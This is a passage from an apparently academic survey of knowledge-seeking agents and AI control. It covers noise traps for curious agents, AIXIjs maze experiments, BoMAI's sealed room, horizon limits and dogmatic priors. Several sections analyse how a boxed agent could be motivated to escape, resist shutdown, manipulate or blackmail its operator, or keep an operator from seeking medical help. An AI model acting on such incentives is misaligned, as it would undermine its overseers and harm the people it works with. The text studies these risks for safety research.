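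| Toss | Expected surprise (bits) | Expected information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1.000 | 0.279 |
| 10th | 0.782 | 0.060 |
| 100th | 0.728 | 0.007 |
| 1,000th | 0.722 | 0.0007 |

Over the first thousand tosses, the Shannon agent can expect to collect about 726 bits of surprise, of which only about 4.4 are information. Its score per toss barely falls after the first ten tosses, while the information-seeking agent's score per toss falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of tosses. If the information-seeking agent could learn 0.05 bits per step elsewhere, it would leave after about a dozen tosses.

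The same decline occurs with sources of noise other than coins. Cohen and colleagues prove that their agent Inq gradually stops exploring even in noisy worlds if its prior has finite entropy, so a source of random percepts cannot keep it exploring. They show that when Inq's probability of exploring at each step is raised to a fixed power, the expected values add up to a finite total over its whole life. With probability 1, the probability of exploring therefore exceeds any given positive threshold only finitely many times, but the proof doesn't show how soon a controller can expect the exploring to stop.

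### The hypotheses decide what counts as noise

The information-seeking agent's resistance to noise depends on its list of hypotheses as well as its utility function. Suppose the list contains only deterministic worlds. The agent then treats the tosses of a random coin as fixed facts it can learn. Each toss rules out about half of the remaining weight and earns about 1 bit, just as it would for the Shannon agent. An infinite list always contains another deterministic world that fits the tosses so far, so the agent can go on watching for ever. The limits on how much an agent can learn in any one world don't apply, because they assume that the true world is on the list.

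Orseau and colleagues avoid this by designing their agent for lists of stochastic environments, in which a hypothesis can predict randomness. They prove that the agent does not count noise as information, and report that it behaved as predicted in various toy experiments.

Even with stochastic hypotheses, whether an agent treats coin tosses as noise or as a source of knowledge depends on how its hypotheses are set up. The agent with the unknown coin has a separate hypothesis for each bias. After n tosses with h heads, its mixture gives heads a probability of (h + 1)/(n + 2). A designer could replace these hypotheses with a single one that always predicts heads with that probability. The new agent would make exactly the same predictions, but with only one hypothesis it would have no weights to update, so its information gain would always be zero and it would have no reason to toss the coin.

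So two agents can predict equally well and still disagree about whether there is anything to learn. This gives a designer some influence over what an information-seeking agent finds interesting. But a rich class of hypotheses would probably contain both the fixed biases and the combined rule, and the agent's interest would then depend on their relative weights.

### The gridworld experiments

The most detailed tests of these agents come from *AIXIjs*, which put all three knowledge-seeking agents in a 10-by-10 grid maze. An agent can move in four directions or stand still, and it perceives which neighbouring tiles are walls. Exact calculation would be far too slow, so the agent plans six steps ahead by simulating 600 possible futures before each move.

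In the "hooked on noise" experiment, one tile beside the starting position emits random percepts. John Aslanides, who wrote the software, gave the tile so many possible percepts that each was less probable than anything the agent expected to find by exploring. The Square and Shannon agents stopped exploring and watched the tile. Their results were so alike that their curves overlap on the graph. The KL agent ignored the tile and explored the maze normally.

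Aslanides built that world to defeat the entropy-seeking agents, so it shows that noise can capture them but not how often this would happen by accident. The next experiment is better evidence about accidental capture because nobody added a noise source to trap the agents. The maze had one dispenser, a tile that gives a reward with probability 3/4. The knowledge-seeking agents do not seek the reward, but they observe whether it arrives.

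Aslanides ran this experiment with two sets of beliefs for the agent. In the simpler one, the agent knows the layout of the maze and is unsure only where the dispenser is. In the richer one, it also has to learn the layout, and it learns about each tile separately. The scores below are the percentage of reachable tiles visited after 200 steps, averaged over 50 runs, with one standard deviation.

| Agent | Knows the layout | Has to learn the layout |
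|---|---|---|
| KL | 77.2 ± 20.6 | 98.8 ± 0.93 |
| Square | 66.2 ± 27.4 | 86.9 ± 7.8 |
| Shannon | 65.9 ± 29.6 | 72.7 ± 10.0 |

When the agents know the layout, a single reward settles the only open question, and the dispenser is then the only thing in the maze that they cannot predict. A reward that arrives with probability 0.75 gives the Shannon agent an average of 0.81 bits of surprise per step, and everything else gives it none, so it stays on the dispenser. The Square agent also stays there, so both are trapped without an adversary.

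The KL agent stops learning at the same moment, but for a better reason, since it now knows everything. All its actions are then worth zero, so it picks among them at random. *AIXIjs* attributes at least part of the agent's 11-point lead over the others to this random wandering. The agent's score of 77.2% is the share of tiles it visited, not the share it learned about, and once it knows the whole maze it has no reason to visit the rest.

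When the agents have to learn the layout, the KL agent's lead is much more meaningful. It visits over 90% of the maze within 100 steps, and it keeps exploring after finding the dispenser because it is still uncertain about the other tiles. The information it expects from revisiting a tile shrinks much as it would for the coin of unknown bias. After n visits to an empty tile, its belief that the tile is empty is (n + 1)/(n + 2), which approaches 1 but never reaches it. Aslanides and colleagues illustrate this with one run in which the agent soon finds the dispenser by chance, then leaves it to explore elsewhere. By step 440, it has discovered more than 90% of the maze and is still gaining a little information from tiles it has seen before.

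The gap between the Square and Shannon agents probably comes mostly from how the planning method handles their scores, not from noise. The method requires the range of possible scores in advance, and the Shannon score has no upper limit, so Aslanides had to guess a limit. If the guess is too low, the agent chases very improbable percepts with very high scores. If it is too high, the planner barely distinguishes good plans from bad ones. The Square agent avoids both problems because its score always lies between −1 and 0.

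One result remains unexplained. When the agents were given the layout, both entropy-seeking agents collected more reward than a reward-maximising agent with the same prior, discount and planner. They were not designed to seek reward, but the tile that dispensed it was also the only source of noise. Aslanides thought it unlikely that the planner found noise more easily than reward, or that a bug in the code affected only reward-based agents. Increasing the reward-maximising agent's simulated futures per move from 600 to 2,000 made little difference.

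This accident hints at a way to control such agents. Because the noise happened to be in the right place, an agent indifferent to its controller's goals achieved them better than an agent built to pursue them.

### Curiosity bonuses and the noisy TV

Engineers who train practical agents face the same problem. They often add a curiosity bonus when rewards are rare, which is an extra reward the agent gives itself for encountering something new. Calculating the exact information gain requires a weight for every hypothesis. A neural network doesn't keep a list of weighted hypotheses, so engineers use substitutes for information gain.

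One common substitute is prediction error. The agent trains a network to predict its next observation and receives a bonus that grows with the network's error. When observations are predictable, the error shrinks as the network learns. For a fair coin, with heads counted as 1 and tails as 0, the best prediction is 0.5, and its squared error stays at 0.25 however long the network trains.

Burda and colleagues demonstrated the consequences in a 2018 study of curiosity-driven agents. They put a television in a simulated maze and let the agent change the channel, which brought up a random picture. Agents with a prediction-error bonus took much longer to learn to reach the goal, although some eventually did. This "noisy TV" became the standard example of the problem. It distracted these agents less than noise would, in theory, distract the ideal Shannon agent, partly because they also received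 a reward for reaching the goal.

Several other bonuses behave differently:

- A novelty bonus depends on how often the agent has seen something, and might shrink with the square root of the number of visits, so that the hundredth visit is worth a tenth of the first. A television with 1,000 pictures eventually becomes boring. Static that never repeats does not.
- Random network distillation, also from 2018, asks the agent to predict the output of a second network whose settings are random but fixed. Since the same picture always produces the same output, the agent can learn to predict it even if it cannot predict which picture will come next. New pictures can still keep the bonus high.
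- A disagreement bonus compares the predictions of several networks. Faced with a fair coin, they all settle on 0.5 and the bonus disappears, which makes disagreement a rough stand-in for information gain.
- A learning-progress bonus, like the one in Nguyen and Oudeyer's robot, rewards a fall in prediction error. Noise offers no lasting progress, so this bonus disappears as well.

| Bonus | For something predictable | For endless, unrepeating noise |
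|---|---|---|
| Shannon surprise | fades | persists |
| Prediction error | fades | persists |
| Novelty | fades | persists |
| Random network distillation | fades | can persist |
| Disagreement | fades | fades |
| Learning progress | fades | fades |
| Information gain | fades | fades |

These are tendencies, and they depend on the networks learning well. A network too small to represent what it sees will keep mispredicting perfectly predictable things, and a prediction-error bonus will reward those mistakes. The predictions of several small networks can also differ on noise for a long time before they converge.

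Noise can distract people too. Volunteers who searched for rewards in a complex environment kept exploring a highly random region that contained none. A drive for novelty explained their decisions better than a drive for information gain or surprise.

Why should a person or machine be curious in a way that noise can exploit? Gruaz et al. (2024), in *Merits of curiosity*, argue that the best signal to follow depends on the purpose of curiosity and the kind of environment. They compared six intrinsic rewards, including novelty, surprise and information gain, across many generated environments. They judged the agents on how many states they discovered, how accurate a model they learned and how evenly they covered the environment. The ranking changed with the environment and the objective, but agents that combined novelty with information gain performed close to the best throughout.

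That result complicates the advice to use only information gain. An agent with limited time may do better if it also seeks novelty, even though this can lead it to pursue noise.

Researchers have also used curiosity bonuses to train language models. In 2025, Dai and colleagues proposed Curiosity-Driven Exploration, a method for models that learn by solving problems with checkable answers. One part of the bonus rewards a model for answers to which it assigned a low probability, which is essentially the Shannon score applied to its own words. Another part rewards disagreement among several estimates of how well the model will do. The method raised scores on a mathematics competition by about three points over standard training.

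A model can earn the first part of this bonus without a television, because it can generate the noise itself. A model trained only to surprise itself could score highly by writing gibberish, so the bonus has to stay small relative to the reward for correct answers. The disagreement part should fade as the estimates converge. The reward for correct answers keeps the model on task, but a pure knowledge-seeking agent has no such reward.

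### Holding an agent with noise

A controller can easily keep an entropy-seeking agent occupied with a source of random noise. The controller doesn't need to know anything the agent doesn't, and the noise never runs out. If the source fills the agent's sensors with equally likely percepts, the agent will not leave it for anything else in the world, however much there is to discover. A teacher with ten bits of information to offer has far less control over the agent.

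The drawback is that the agent learns nothing while it watches a source it already understands. After a million steps, its weights are the same as on the first. If the source fails, the agent will start exploring where it left off, just as interested in whatever the controller wanted to keep it away from. The controller gains time to build better safeguards but gets no research out of the agent in the meantime.

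An agent captured by noise does not become easier to switch off either. If it receives 10 bits of surprise per step and has a discount factor of 0.9, its future is always worth 100 bits, whereas the value of an information-seeking agent's future would fall as it had less left to learn. The captured agent therefore has a permanent reason to protect itself and its source of noise.

A controller could try to get work out of the agent by supplying noise only when it obeys. The noise would then act as an ordinary reward, except that it would keep its value however often the controller gave it. But the agent could also get noise easily, by flipping a coin or pointing a camera at static, and then it would have no need to earn it. The controller would have to keep the agent away from every other good source of randomness, which is difficult because there are so many.

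Using noise to control an agent also depends on a defect that most designers would want to fix, since an agent that keeps watching static is useless for research. The fix is easy, at least in a small simulation such as *AIXIjs*, where the agents differ only in the one line of code that defines their utility.

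## Confining an agent to part of its environment

A controller who cannot reward an agent enough to make it stay in part of its environment can try to confine it there. EA Forum's *AI boxing*, a reference entry on an online discussion site, defines boxing as constructing a powerful AI's environment so that it interacts with the outside world as little as possible. A knowledge-seeking agent is hard to confine this way because it stays only while there is something left to learn inside, and it uses that up as it learns.

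Suppose a room holds 6 bits of information, and each step inside reveals half of what is left, so the agent learns 3 bits, then 1.5, then 0.75. Outside, the agent could learn 1 bit per step for as long as it runs. The room contains no information about the outside, so studying the room doesn't reduce the agent's uncertainty about what is outside.

Each extra step in the room delays everything the agent would learn outside by one step. With discount γ, the outside is worth 1/(1 − γ) bits if the agent leaves now and γ/(1 − γ) bits if it leaves one step later, so waiting always loses exactly 1 bit. The agent stays for two steps, then leaves because a third would yield only 0.75 of the 1.5 bits left to learn in the room.

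Now suppose that getting out takes ten steps, during which the agent learns nothing. At a discount of 0.9, this reduces the value of the outside, and so the loss from delaying, to 35% of what it was. The agent waits until the room offers less than 0.35 bits, so it stays for four steps instead of two before starting to leave. An agent with a discount of 0.99 still starts after two. A barrier that only takes time to cross therefore does little to keep a patient agent inside.

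The controller could also bring books or recordings about the outside into the room, so that the agent would have less to gain from leaving. But the controller would have to keep finding new material, like the teacher with ten bits.

### Limits on actions, percepts and time

A controller can restrict what an agent does, what it observes, or how much of the future it counts.

An agent chooses among the actions it has, so it never plans to use one it knows it lacks. It is harder to limit what its available actions affect. Even an agent that can only print text may affect the rest of its environment, because a person may read the text and act on it.

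Limits on percepts slow learning. For example, replacing the agent's camera with a lamp that is either on or off cuts the most it can expect to learn per step to 1 bit. If the agent were certain that its percepts could never depend on the outside, the outside would have no value to it, however far ahead it looked. This value depends on the agent's hypotheses as well as on the wiring. As long as one hypothesis includes a route from the outside to the agent's sensors, the outside keeps some value.

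A controller can limit an agent's time by stopping it at step 100, or a designer can give it a utility function that counts only the first 100 steps. If the agent's utility function also counts later steps, the agent has a reason to resist being stopped, because it would lose the utility it could have gained from them. A utility function that ends at step 100 removes this reason, since the agent loses no utility by being stopped then.

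### BoMAI's sealed room

The most detailed theory of confinement combines all three limits in an agent called BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence). *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) proposed it as an AI that would not seek power over the world, and *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), by the same three researchers, extended the theory. BoMAI maximises reward, so it is not a knowledge-seeking agent, but it uses expected information gain to decide when a human mentor should choose its actions.

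BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. At each step it prints a short text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. Each episode has a fixed number of steps. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the computer first ends the episode by filling any remaining steps with blank observations and rewards of 0. The next episode begins only when an operator starts it, and the door then locks again.

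At the start of each episode, BoMAI picks the hypothesis with the highest weight. It then chooses the actions that this hypothesis predicts will bring the most reward in that episode and ignores reward in later episodes.

This should make BoMAI indifferent to the outside world. It cannot affect anything outside until the door opens, and by then it has received all the reward it is designed to maximize. AIXI, by contrast, counts reward far into the future, so it would gain from taking control of whatever determines its reward. Cohen and colleagues call BoMAI "unambitious" because it lacks this incentive.

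Cohen and colleagues include a human operator to grade tasks that nobody knows how to grade automatically, such as proposing a research programme. The operator is not there for safety, which depends instead on a room that no information can leave while the door is closed. They sketch such a room with nested layers of glass, concrete and near-vacuum, and think a large company could afford it.

### What BoMAI has to believe

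Even in a perfect room, BoMAI may have a reason to influence the outside world, because it acts on beliefs that may be wrong. Suppose it considers two hypotheses about its reward. In the first, the reward is the number the operator types. In the second, it is the number stored in the computer's memory, which someone could change later. Both hypotheses predict the same rewards as long as nobody tampers with the memory. But under the second hypothesis, BoMAI could gain by persuading the operator to start something outside that eventually alters the memory.

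Ordinary experience cannot separate these hypotheses, so Cohen and colleagues separate them through the prior. They write each hypothesis as a program with two working memories. One is unlimited, but the program can use it only between episodes. During an episode, the program has to predict observations and rewards using a memory of ℓ cells, and its starting weight contains the factor

β^ℓ, with β between 0 and 1.

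Each extra cell therefore lowers a hypothesis's prior probability. A program that treats the outside world as frozen during an episode, and updates it afterwards, needs fewer cells than one that tracks the outside world as it changes. The 2021 version also counts the program's internal states, since doubling their number is equivalent to adding a cell.

Suppose the typed-reward hypothesis needs 1,000 cells and the stored-reward hypothesis needs 1,020. If β is 0.5 and they are otherwise equal, the stored-reward hypothesis starts with about a millionth of the other's weight. Because both make the same predictions, evidence never changes this ratio.

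The penalty also slows learning. With the same β, a crude hypothesis that needs 100 cells starts with 2⁹⁰⁰ times the weight of an accurate one that needs 1,000. The accurate hypothesis catches up only after the evidence has doubled its relative weight 900 times.

### What the theorems establish

Cohen and colleagues prove results about both ability and safety. Over successive episodes, BoMAI's leading hypothesis comes to predict accurately what will happen when either BoMAI or its mentor chooses the actions. BoMAI's expected reward per episode eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's, and the probability that it asks the mentor for help falls to zero.

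The safety theorem concerns "benign" hypotheses. A benign hypothesis is one in which an episode's rewards do not depend on any outside events caused by BoMAI's actions in that episode. Cohen and colleagues prove that, as β approaches 0, the probability that BoMAI's leading hypothesis is benign in every episode after some point approaches 1. They do not bound when that point comes or say how small β must be.

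These results rest on two main assumptions. The first is that BoMAI's list of hypotheses includes both the true environment and the mentor's true way of acting, which requires a list so enormous that the algorithm is impossible to run. The second, used in the safety theorem, is that any sufficiently accurate hypothesis that is not benign needs more memory during an episode than the true one does. This seems plausible, since modelling a room and the world around it should take more memory than modelling the room alone, but nobody has proved it.

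Cohen and colleagues looked for evidence in a public leaderboard of learning programs. For each of ten simulated tasks, they took the smallest neural network among the programs that scored above the median. They used the width of its widest layer as a rough measure of memory, and the number of variables describing the task's state as a measure of the environment's size. The widest layers had 8 to 24 units for tasks with two to four variables, and 400 or 1,600 units for tasks with 24 variables.

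The trend fits the assumption, but the test is indirect. The two largest tasks had the same number of variables, but one network was four times as wide as the other, so something besides the size of the environment affects how much memory a program uses. These networks also had to perform a task well, which may not require modelling the whole environment. Cohen and colleagues propose a better test as the next step, which would compare an environment with a larger one that contains it.

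### Objections to the design

Michael Cohen posted an early version of the theory, in *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* (2019), on a forum for AI safety researchers and offered prizes for the best comments. Some objections concerned a penalty on computing time, which Cohen and colleagues later replaced with the penalty on memory. Wei Dai won the largest prize for suggesting that BoMAI's leading hypothesis might be a short program that simulates intelligent aliens. The aliens would predict the operator accurately until BoMAI trusted them, then use their predictions to manipulate it. The revised theory relies on its assumption about memory to rule out such hypotheses.

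Other objections also apply to the revised design. BoMAI has an incentive to give answers that convince the operator, whether or not they are correct. Cohen and colleagues accept this, but argue that it is safe to experiment with an unambitious AI until its answers improve. A team could hear a proposal in one episode and ask for the best argument against it in the next, and so get better at judging the answers. Dai replied that this amounts to searching by hand through a huge tree of arguments and counterarguments, each of which BoMAI has also chosen because it sounds good. Paul Christiano argued that someone who relied on such a system would soon fall behind people whose AI advisers had fewer restrictions.

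The rule about the door gives BoMAI an incentive to keep the operator in the room. Dai imagined an operator who describes some symptoms and asks whether they need emergency treatment. Even if the right answer is yes, BoMAI would earn more reward by saying no, because an operator who heard yes would leave and the rewards would stop. One suggested remedy was to let the operator give a single reward for the whole episode, so that BoMAI would gain nothing by prolonging it.

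A more serious worry is that the operator eventually leaves. Dai suggested that BoMAI might earn high rewards by persuading the operator to adopt an appealing but harmful world view, which the operator could then spread. BoMAI would not be optimizing for that outcome, but might cause it anyway. Cohen replied that an AI is unlikely to cause something as surprising as human extinction by accident. This makes harm less likely, but Cohen agreed that nobody could rule out side effects completely.

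Cohen and colleagues consider whether BoMAI could blackmail the operator by threatening to cause damage outside the room unless it gets a high reward. They think the threat would be weak, because BoMAI can affect the outside only through the operator, who could prevent the damage by leaving and doing nothing. This defence works if the operator recognises the threat and stays calm.

Several commenters doubted that any room could hold a superintelligent AI. One pointed out that any proof that escape is impossible would depend on current physics being correct. Cohen replied that such a proof would still be useful if the physics is very probably right, but accepted that the design is unsafe if the room is not secure.

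The theorem also leaves open what happens early on. A commenter noted that a bad hypothesis could cause trouble any finite number of times without contradicting the theorem. Cohen and colleagues answer informally that BoMAI would learn very quickly that an open door means no more reward, long before it knew enough about the outside world to make plans there. This expectation is reasonable, but the proof doesn't cover it.

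### Seven bits inside, a hundred outside

Suppose a knowledge-seeking agent replaces BoMAI and maximizes information gain instead of reward. Seven steps of the episode remain, and the agent expects to learn 1 bit in each. It could instead get the door opened now. It would then see blank screens for the rest of the episode, but would learn 100 bits outside immediately after the episode was due to end. It will not get this chance again.

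The agent's choice depends on what it counts:

| What the agent counts | Value of staying | Value of leaving | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only this episode | 7 bits | 0 bits | Stays |
| All future steps equally | 7 bits | 100 bits | Leaves |
| All future steps, discount 0.9 | 5.2 bits | 47.8 bits | Leaves |
| All future steps, discount 0.5 | 1.98 bits | 0.78 bits | Stays |

The room and the door are the same in every row. Only the agent's horizon changes, and that decides whether it wants to leave.

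Steep discounting can also keep the agent inside, but less reliably than counting only what it learns during the episode. With these numbers, the discount factor has to be below about 0.59, which puts 99% of the weight on the next nine steps. Even at 0.5, the agent would leave if it could learn more than 254 bits outside, whereas an agent that counts only the episode would stay however much it could learn afterwards.

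The walls still matter because they keep the outside from being useful to the agent during the episode. If the room had an open network connection, the agent might learn 20 bits from the outside in the same seven steps, and it would prefer that to 7 bits even if it counted only information gained during the episode. Without walls, a capable agent with a short horizon could therefore still have plenty of reason to interfere with the world, as long as it could do so quickly.

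In the forum discussion of BoMAI in *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, one commenter said that "myopia", the short horizon, makes the difference. The commenter also posed a dilemma: if the AI does not want to get out, the box need not be secure, and if it cannot get out, the AI need not be safe. Cohen maintained that BoMAI was "truly boxed". The example supports the commenter's point about the horizon, but not the whole dilemma, because the agent's lack of a reason to leave depends on the box being secure.

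Another commenter wondered whether it would be enough for the agent to believe that the box worked. It would be enough for a single decision, since the agent acts on its beliefs. But a knowledge-seeking agent looks for evidence about its surroundings, so a false belief that the box worked would be easy to overturn unless the agent could never observe evidence against it.

### Where a knowledge-seeking agent differs

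The agent's horizon is part of its utility function, so learning doesn't lengthen it. In this respect, confinement lasts better than rewarding the agent with knowledge. But staying becomes less valuable to the agent over time. If it learned 7 bits from a room today, it may learn almost nothing there after a few more episodes.

Once the agent has explored the whole room, it has no reason to stay. It also has no reason to leave if it is certain that leaving will teach it nothing, but a real learner would rarely be that certain. BoMAI plans with one hypothesis at a time, so the safety theorem requires only that the leading hypothesis be benign. A knowledge-seeking agent cannot plan that way, because an agent that considers only one hypothesis has nothing to learn. It has to consider all its hypotheses, including improbable ones in which leaving teaches it something before the episode ends.

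Suppose the agent gives 1% weight to the hypothesis that opening the door will replace the blank screens with views of the outside, worth 10 bits in each of the seven remaining steps. Opening the door is then worth 0.01 × 70 = 0.7 bits, plus 0.08 bits for finding out whether the hypothesis is true, or 0.78 bits in total. The agent still prefers to stay while staying is worth 7 bits, but prefers to have the door opened once staying is worth less than 0.78 bits.

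If the screens go blank, the agent drops that idea permanently and has less reason to try the door again. But it may have many other improbable ideas to test, and it becomes more willing to test them as the room becomes less interesting. A controller could delay these tests by bringing new material into the room between episodes, or by giving such ideas very little weight in the agent's prior.

For a knowledge-seeking agent, the operator may be the most informative thing in the room. BoMAI tries to say whatever will earn a high reward, whereas a knowledge-seeking agent would say whatever it expects to produce the most informative reply. It might ask sensible questions, but it might also provoke the operator to see what happens. The agent would also have a reason to discourage the operator from leaving, as in Dai's medical example, because it would learn nothing from the blank screens that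 follow.

The controller also loses much of BoMAI's usefulness. A reward directs BoMAI towards a task, but a knowledge-seeking agent has no reason to solve the operator's problems or report what it has learned. The short horizon also limits the agent's research, because it will not spend one episode preparing an experiment whose results arrive in the next.

Cohen and colleagues describe a variant of BoMAI that receives no reward and seeks to increase the operator's knowledge instead of its own. At the end of each episode, the operator reads a description of a possible event and estimates its probability, and the AI tries to make that estimate as accurate as possible. If the event happens, an estimate of 80% scores log₂ 0.8, or −0.32, while an estimate of 50% scores −1. The AI learns from a record of which past events happened. Under its hypotheses, its actions cannot change that record, so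 it has no incentive to try to rig the results.

This gives the AI a reason to tell the operator useful things, but it makes the room essential again. Cohen and colleagues warn that without the room, the AI would have an incentive to gain power and replace the operator with an agent that is better at prediction.

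## Setting the agent's prior beliefs

A controller who designs an agent also chooses its prior, and could use that prior instead of a lock to keep the agent in a room. An agent that starts out nearly certain there is nothing to learn outside the room has little reason to leave. This works only as long as the agent holds that belief, which can be far longer if it chooses its own evidence than if it only observes.

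### How a passive learner loses its bias

Suppose first that the agent only observes. Write μ for the true hypothesis and w(μ) for its prior weight. The mixture is a weighted sum that includes the term w(μ)·μ, and none of the other terms is negative, so for any run of n percepts

ξ(e₁…eₙ) ≥ w(μ) · μ(e₁…eₙ)

Rearranging and taking logarithms gives

log₂ [ μ(e₁…eₙ) / ξ(e₁…eₙ) ] ≤ log₂ [ 1/w(μ) ]

The probability of a run is the product of the probabilities at each step, so the left side is a sum with one term per step. Now average each term over the percepts that the true world would produce. The term for a step becomes the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true probabilities and the mixture's, which is zero if they agree and positive otherwise. Adding these up gives

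total expected prediction error ≤ log₂ [ 1/w(μ) ]

The limit doesn't depend on the number of steps, so it covers the agent's whole life. With the Solomonoff prior, the right side is K(μ), the length in bits of the true world's program. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) uses a version for squared errors, which add up to at most 0.69 times that length.

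Because the limit on total expected error grows only logarithmically as the true hypothesis's prior probability shrinks, even a large bias against that hypothesis adds little to the learner's expected error. If the prior probability is one half, the limit is 1 bit. If it is one in a million, the limit is 20 bits, and the expected number of steps on which the error exceeds 0.1 bits is at most 200.

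Suppose a lamp lights nine times in ten, but the agent starts out 99.9% sure that it lights half the time and gives the true rate the remaining 0.1%. Each observation moves the odds towards the true rate by 0.53 bits on average. The agent starts about 10 bits away from even odds, so it needs about 19 observations to reach them. If the controller had set the prior probability of the true rate to one in a million, a thousand times lower, the agent would need about 38 observations, only twice as many.

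A controller could still delay the agent's learning for a long time by giving the truth a small enough prior weight. With a weight of 2^(−1000), the lamp agent would need about 1,900 observations. But the controller has to know in advance which truth to make improbable, and the delay ends once the agent has seen enough evidence.

The bound also limits the total amount of error but not when it occurs. If two hypotheses agree about the lamp until New Year's Day and disagree afterwards, the agent can't distinguish them before that day. A bias about the distant future can therefore last a long time.

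### Weights of zero

Bayes' rule multiplies each hypothesis's weight by a number, so a weight that starts at zero stays there. The bound guarantees nothing in this case, because the logarithm of 1/0 is infinite. If the lamp agent had only the biases 50% and 80% on its list, it would become sure of 80%, the nearer of the two, and never reach 90%.

A controller might therefore want to delete dangerous truths from the agent's list of possible worlds. In a list as large as AIXI's, deleting a single world achieves almost nothing. Another world behaves identically for the first billion steps and then differs trivially. Because its program is only slightly longer, the agent would soon come to believe in this near-copy instead. The controller would have to delete every world that resembles the unwanted one, and the agent would then be unable to understand much of what it might encounter.

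Deletion can also fail abruptly. If the agent receives a percept that every hypothesis on its list had ruled out, ξ(e) is zero and Bayes' rule divides by zero, so the theory no longer defines what the agent believes or does next. The priors in the rest of this section avoid this by giving every hypothesis some weight.

### Evidence the agent never gathers

When an agent acts, the bound still applies, but only to the percepts that follow the actions it takes. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* states a corresponding result for value. If the agent's prior gives the true world some weight, its estimate of the value of whatever policy it follows converges to the true value with probability 1. The result does not cover policies the agent does not follow.

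Suppose there are two corridors, and the agent's hypotheses agree about the left one but disagree about the right one. Each time the agent goes left, every hypothesis assigns the same probability to what it perceives, so Bayes' rule leaves their weights unchanged. After a million trips down the left corridor, the agent predicts that corridor perfectly, but its beliefs about the right one are the same as at the start. Its total prediction error is tiny, as the bound guarantees.

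So a bias about the right corridor lasts as long as the agent has no reason to go there. A reward-maximising agent that expects more reward in the left corridor than in the right may never have a reason.

### The dogmatic prior theorem

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved how far a designer can push this. Choose any policy that a computer could carry out, such as "always go left" or "do nothing", and any positive number ε, however small. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and values are scaled in the same way, so a world that always pays the maximum has value 1. Leike and Hutter show that there is a prior with two properties:

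- It gives every environment on AIXI's list some weight.
- Whenever AIXI has followed the chosen policy so far, and the policy's expected value is above ε, the policy's next action is the only optimal one.

The proof starts from an ordinary mixture ξ and builds one new environment, ν. As long as the agent follows the policy, ν produces percepts with the probabilities that ξ predicts. After the first departure from the policy, ν pays 0 for ever, a fate Leike and Hutter call "hell". The new prior combines the two:

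ξ′ = ½ · ν + (ε/2) · ξ

These weights stand in the ratio 1 to ε, so ν has a share of 1/(1+ε) and the ordinary mixture has a share of ε/(1+ε). While the agent obeys, ν and ξ give every percept the same probability, so experience never changes these shares. At each step the agent compares

- obeying, which is worth at least V, the policy's expected value under ξ
- departing, which is worth at most ε/(1+ε), since ν then pays nothing and the ordinary mixture can promise at most 1

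Obeying is better than departing if V is above ε. With ε = 0.01, the agent is 99% sure that departing leads to hell, so departing is worth at most 0.0099. It will keep following a policy that earns an average of 0.02 per step, even if the right corridor would earn 1.

The condition on V matters most for a controller. V is the policy's value under the original mixture ξ, given what the agent has seen so far, so it may be too optimistic at first. But the agent learns the true value of the policy it follows, so in the long run that value must stay above ε. If the rewards stop, the theorem no longer applies, and the agent may try something else because it has little reward to lose.

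A controller can make ε smaller to guard against periods when the policy's value is low. If the agent counts only a fixed number of steps, there are only finitely many possible histories, so some ε is below the policy's value in all of them. Leike and Hutter conclude that such an agent will follow the policy for its entire life.

This prior is hardly biased for prediction. Every hypothesis in the ordinary mixture keeps at least ε/2 of its old weight, so the limit on total error rises by at most log₂(2/ε), or about 7.6 bits for ε = 0.01. A passive learner would overcome this bias after a few informative observations, but AIXI may never overcome it.

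The proof in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* shows more clearly that the agent is not ignorant of its surroundings. It pairs each environment with a twin that behaves identically while the agent follows the policy but sends it to hell if it departs, and moves most of the environment's prior weight to the twin. As the agent follows the policy, it learns which environment it is in, and the weights of the wrong environments fall. But the right environment and its twin gain weight together, so the agent's belief that departing leads to hell stays as strong as it was.

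Leike and Hutter use the theorem to argue against the idea that AIXI is the most intelligent possible agent. A standard measure of intelligence averages an agent's reward over all computable worlds, weighted by a prior. AIXI scores close to the minimum under one prior, and an agent that does nothing scores close to the maximum under another. In another of their examples, the agent predicts bits and receives a reward of 1 for each correct guess. A dogmatic prior can make AIXI follow a policy that gets only a third of the guesses right, which is worse than guessing at random.

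### Where the dogma fails

An agent that looks only one step ahead succeeds at this prediction task despite the prior. Leike and Hutter call such an agent "so hedonistic that no threat of hell can deter it". Hell takes away only future rewards, so a dogmatic prior more strongly affects an agent that takes more of the future into account.

A dogmatic prior also fails to control the agent when the agent's list contains only worlds with a finite number of situations, each of which the agent can reach again from any other. No mistake is permanent in these worlds, so the designer cannot threaten the agent with hell. An agent whose horizon keeps growing then approaches the best possible performance. This exception does not apply to AIXI, because its list includes worlds with every kind of trap.

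A prior can also have lasting effects without any threat of hell. In the AIXIjs mazes, reward-maximising agents largely stopped exploring after about 150 steps. In one larger maze, such an agent explored widely but then settled at a poor dispenser and never found a better one elsewhere. It stopped searching because it expected more reward from staying than from exploring further, even though its beliefs were not designed to mislead it.

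The same software shows a milder use of the prior. One agent tested its hypotheses in a fixed order, beginning with dispensers near its starting position. In a simple maze without noise, it did significantly better than an agent that considered every location equally likely, because the second agent often went deep into the maze before checking all the nearby tiles. A designer can therefore use a prior to choose where an agent looks first, and evidence will later correct that prior.

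Leike and Hutter attribute the underlying problem to discounting. The agent values the present more than the future, so it has to start exploiting early, when it still depends heavily on its prior. They recommend adding exploration. BayesExp, an agent designed by Tor Lattimore, calculates how much information it could gain over its horizon. If the amount exceeds a threshold, which falls over time, the agent seeks information for a while. Otherwise it maximises reward. BayesExp is weakly asymptotically optimal whatever its prior, so adding a knowledge-seeking component is enough to overcome a dogmatic prior.

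The 2015 paper lists strong asymptotic optimality as impossible, but Cohen and colleagues proved in 2019 that their agent Inq achieves it in all computable stochastic environments if its horizon is bounded. Leike and Hutter point out that adding exploration forces BayesExp to take actions that it predicts are very likely to be harmful or dangerous.

### Learning about actions not taken

If an agent that seeks information only some of the time can escape a dogmatic prior, an agent that always seeks it should too. This fits Orseau and colleagues' 2013 result that their agent learns to predict even the consequences of actions it does not take.

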